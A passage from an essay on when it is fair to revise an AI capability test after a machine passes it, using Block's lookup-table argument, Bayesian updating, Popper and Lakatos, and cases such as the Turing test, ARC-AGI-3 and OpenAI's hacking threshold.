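Block had considered changing the definition so that a machine counts as intelligent only if it avoids this exponential growth. He called the change ad hoc because its only purpose was to exclude his example, and warned that the next example might require another change. Shieber disagrees because the machine's fault is that it has memorised its answers, and the extra condition rules out exactly that. Shieber's argument is stronger, since we would object to memorising in any test, and a machine that memorises can be expected to fail on questions it has not stored.

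McDermott, who had defended Deep Blue in 1997, doubts that Block's memorising machine is obviously unintelligent. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) starts with an intelligent program that imitates Aunt Bertha. Someone could work out in advance how it would respond to every possible first question, then every possible second question, and so on until the hour-long test ends. The result is Block's table. Each step is mechanical and leaves the program's answers unchanged, so McDermott sees no reason to deny the table whatever mental states the program had.

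His argument assumes that a program could have mental states, which some philosophers deny. One could also reply that the thinking happened when somebody worked out the answers, and that the table only plays them back, as a recording plays back a singer. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language shows that it lacks intelligence, so we don't need to look inside it.

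Block's machine could not be built for free conversation, but it would be easy to build for a published benchmark. The standard collection of Winograd schemas has 273 sentences, so a table with 273 entries would get full marks. Shieber's defence works only when interrogators can ask almost anything. He points out that a transcript of a brilliant conversation proves little to outsiders, because they can't tell whether the interrogator kept to topics the machine's makers had prepared.

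Block suggested an intermediate case, in which a machine with a modest store of replies and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who misread questions and get bored. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to machines that rely entirely on memorised answers. We have to give a modern language model new questions to find out whether it has used such a mixture.

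### How much a shortcut weakens a pass

Bayes' rule tells us how much to change a probability when we get new evidence. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that a system is generally intelligent. A general system passes our test 95 percent of the time, and a system that is not general passes 5 percent of the time. If the system passes, the probability that it is general becomes

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 68 percent.

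Then someone discovers a shortcut that lets systems without general intelligence pass 60 percent of the time. The same pass now gives

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095 / 0.635 ≈ 15 percent.

It may help to imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 are general:

| | General systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone finds the shortcut | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 68% |
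| After someone finds it | 95 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 15% |

The critics are right that the pass is now much weaker evidence, but it still raises the probability that the system is general from 10 to 15 percent. It would be no evidence at all only if systems that aren't general passed as often as general ones.

Whether to act is a separate matter. Under the earlier rule, if failing to act when necessary is nine times as bad as acting unnecessarily, we should act when the probability that action is necessary is above 10 percent. At 15 percent we should still act, even though the test is poor. To be excused from a promise to act, a company would have to show both that the test had a flaw and that the flaw brought the probability below 10 percent.

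In this example, the probability was at the threshold before the test, so any evidence in favour would have been enough. If we had started at 5 percent, a pass on the original test would have raised the probability to 50 percent, but a pass on the weakened test only to about 8 percent. The company could fairly have called off the action in that case. People who agree on a test should therefore write down their starting probability too. Otherwise a company that wants to avoid acting can claim after the pass that it had always thought general intelligence extremely unlikely.

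A shortcut in a test doesn't show that the system used it. Testers can remove the shortcut and test the system again. If the system passes a new test with the original error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the probability that it has the capability rises from 15 percent to about 77 percent. If it fails, the critics were probably right.

The same reasoning applies to low scores. In July 2026 the technology writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 terribly low for games that people could beat with reasonable ease. Anyone who took that score as evidence that the model lacked general ability has to treat Astra's much higher score as at least some evidence that Astra has it. If failing a test would lower the probability that a model has general ability, passing must raise it, because the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted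 by how likely each result is, has to equal the probability we started with.

Passing and failing need not change the probability by the same amount, though. On the weakened test, 5 of the 100 general systems fail, along with 360 of the 900 others. A system that fails has about a 1.4 percent chance of being general, which is about a seventh of the original 10 percent. Passing raises the probability by only half, to about 15 percent. It can therefore be consistent to take a failure very seriously and a pass much less so.

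### Four checks for a fair revision

Scientists have a similar problem when an observation contradicts a theory. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers kept the theory and suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This was more than an excuse because they calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that place. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

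The philosopher Karl Popper accepted an assumption added to save a theory from a failed test only if it made the theory easier to test. Imre Lakatos asked whether the change predicted anything new and whether some of those predictions came true. If scientists only patched a theory after each failure, he thought their research was degenerating. In medicine and psychology, researchers can preregister a study by recording their hypothesis and method of analysis before they collect data, so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation invented later.

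These ideas suggest four checks for anyone who wants to revise a test that a machine has passed:

1. Somebody made the objection before the pass.
2. The objection names evidence that could have gone the other way.
3. The objection would count equally against a person who passed in the same way.
4. Whoever revises the test states a new pass mark.

The first check works like preregistration, because an objection made before the result can't be a reaction to it. It can't be an absolute rule, because some faults become visible only after a pass. A late objection should have to meet a higher standard on the other checks, much as researchers treat an unplanned finding as something to test in the next study. If critics raise a hundred complaints about every test in advance, one of them will fit whatever happens, so the parties should agree beforehand on a short list of objections that would cancel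 a pass.

The second check, which comes from Popper, is whether any result could count against the objection. If a critic says that a model has memorised the answers, testers can write new questions, and the critic is wrong if the score stays the same. An objection fails this check if the critic says only that the model imitates understanding.

Some objections that sound untestable can be made testable. Alexander recalls that around 2004 many philosophers thought a computer that claimed to be conscious, without being programmed to, would probably be right. Chatbots have since made such claims, and people object that they are copying human writing. In principle, someone could test this objection by training a model on text that never mentions consciousness. If the model still claimed to be conscious, copying would be a poor explanation.

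The third check identifies objections that apply only to machines. Jones deserves no credit for copying grandmasters' moves, whether he is a person or a robot. Block gives the similar example of someone who has memorised replies in Chinese but understands only English. By contrast, the objection that a machine merely calculates would also count against brains if brain cells turned out to do something similar.

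The words "in the same way" matter because a test can be valid for people but not for machines. It is fair to fail a machine that has only memorised the driving-test routes, because we would also fail a learner who had done the same.

The fourth check exposes the people who revise a test to the risk of being wrong again. Block would object that one can refute a bad definition without having a better one. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without knowing what life is. That is a good defence of a critic, who only has to find the fault. But people who promised to act after a pass still need to know when to act, and if they withdraw the test without replacing it, they also withdraw the promise. Until they agree on a new pass mark, they should keep the old test and recalculate what a pass means.

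### Applying the checks

The table applies the checks to four tests that machines have passed or nearly mastered.

| Test and objection | Made before the pass? | Could evidence have gone the other way? | Counts against people too? | New pass mark? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test: a short chat is too easy to fake | Yes | Yes, in long tests with expert judges | Yes | From a few critics | Fair from critics who accept a harder version |
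| Winograd schemas: they do not test common sense | Yes, by outsiders | Yes, on new sentences and everyday tasks | Yes | No | Fair, but unfinished |
| ARC-AGI-3: a near-perfect score does not prove AGI | Yes, at launch | Only partly | Partly | No | Fair about these games, but no score would be enough |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking: no objection from OpenAI | Does not apply | Yes, Astra could have failed to find new flaws | Yes, the method makes no difference | The old one stands | OpenAI accepted the result |

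A person who won a Turing test by replying in fewer than five words would have shown us very little, so objecting to GPT-4.5's persona is not prejudice against machines. But critics who reject the short test should say which longer test they would accept, as Kapor did in 2002 when he agreed to two-hour interviews. If a machine passes under those rules, he will need a much better reason to reject the result than someone who never agreed to any rules.

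The revision of the Winograd schemas is more credible because two of the test's designers endorsed it, and people don't usually endorse changes to their own tests to protect their pride. But the designers set no pass mark for the new kinds of test they suggested, so people would have the same argument again if a system did well on one.

ARC Prize clearly passes the first check. Its point that the games are closed worlds also applies to people to some extent, because someone who is excellent at games may be very bad at running a household. ARC Prize fails the fourth check because it has set no limit on its search for tasks that people find easier than machines do.

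Block's argument hardly matters for the hacking threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser. A machine with the intelligence of a toaster would be just as dangerous if it could do that. When a test measures a harmful ability directly, how the machine passed is no reason to reject the result.

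The disagreement over Astra was therefore about what OpenAI did next, and the checks can't settle that. They will be useful when OpenAI publishes the new framework it has promised. If the company raises the Critical threshold, it will be changing a pass mark soon after its own model met it. It should then be able to point to an objection made before August 2026 and say what a model would have to do to reach the new threshold.
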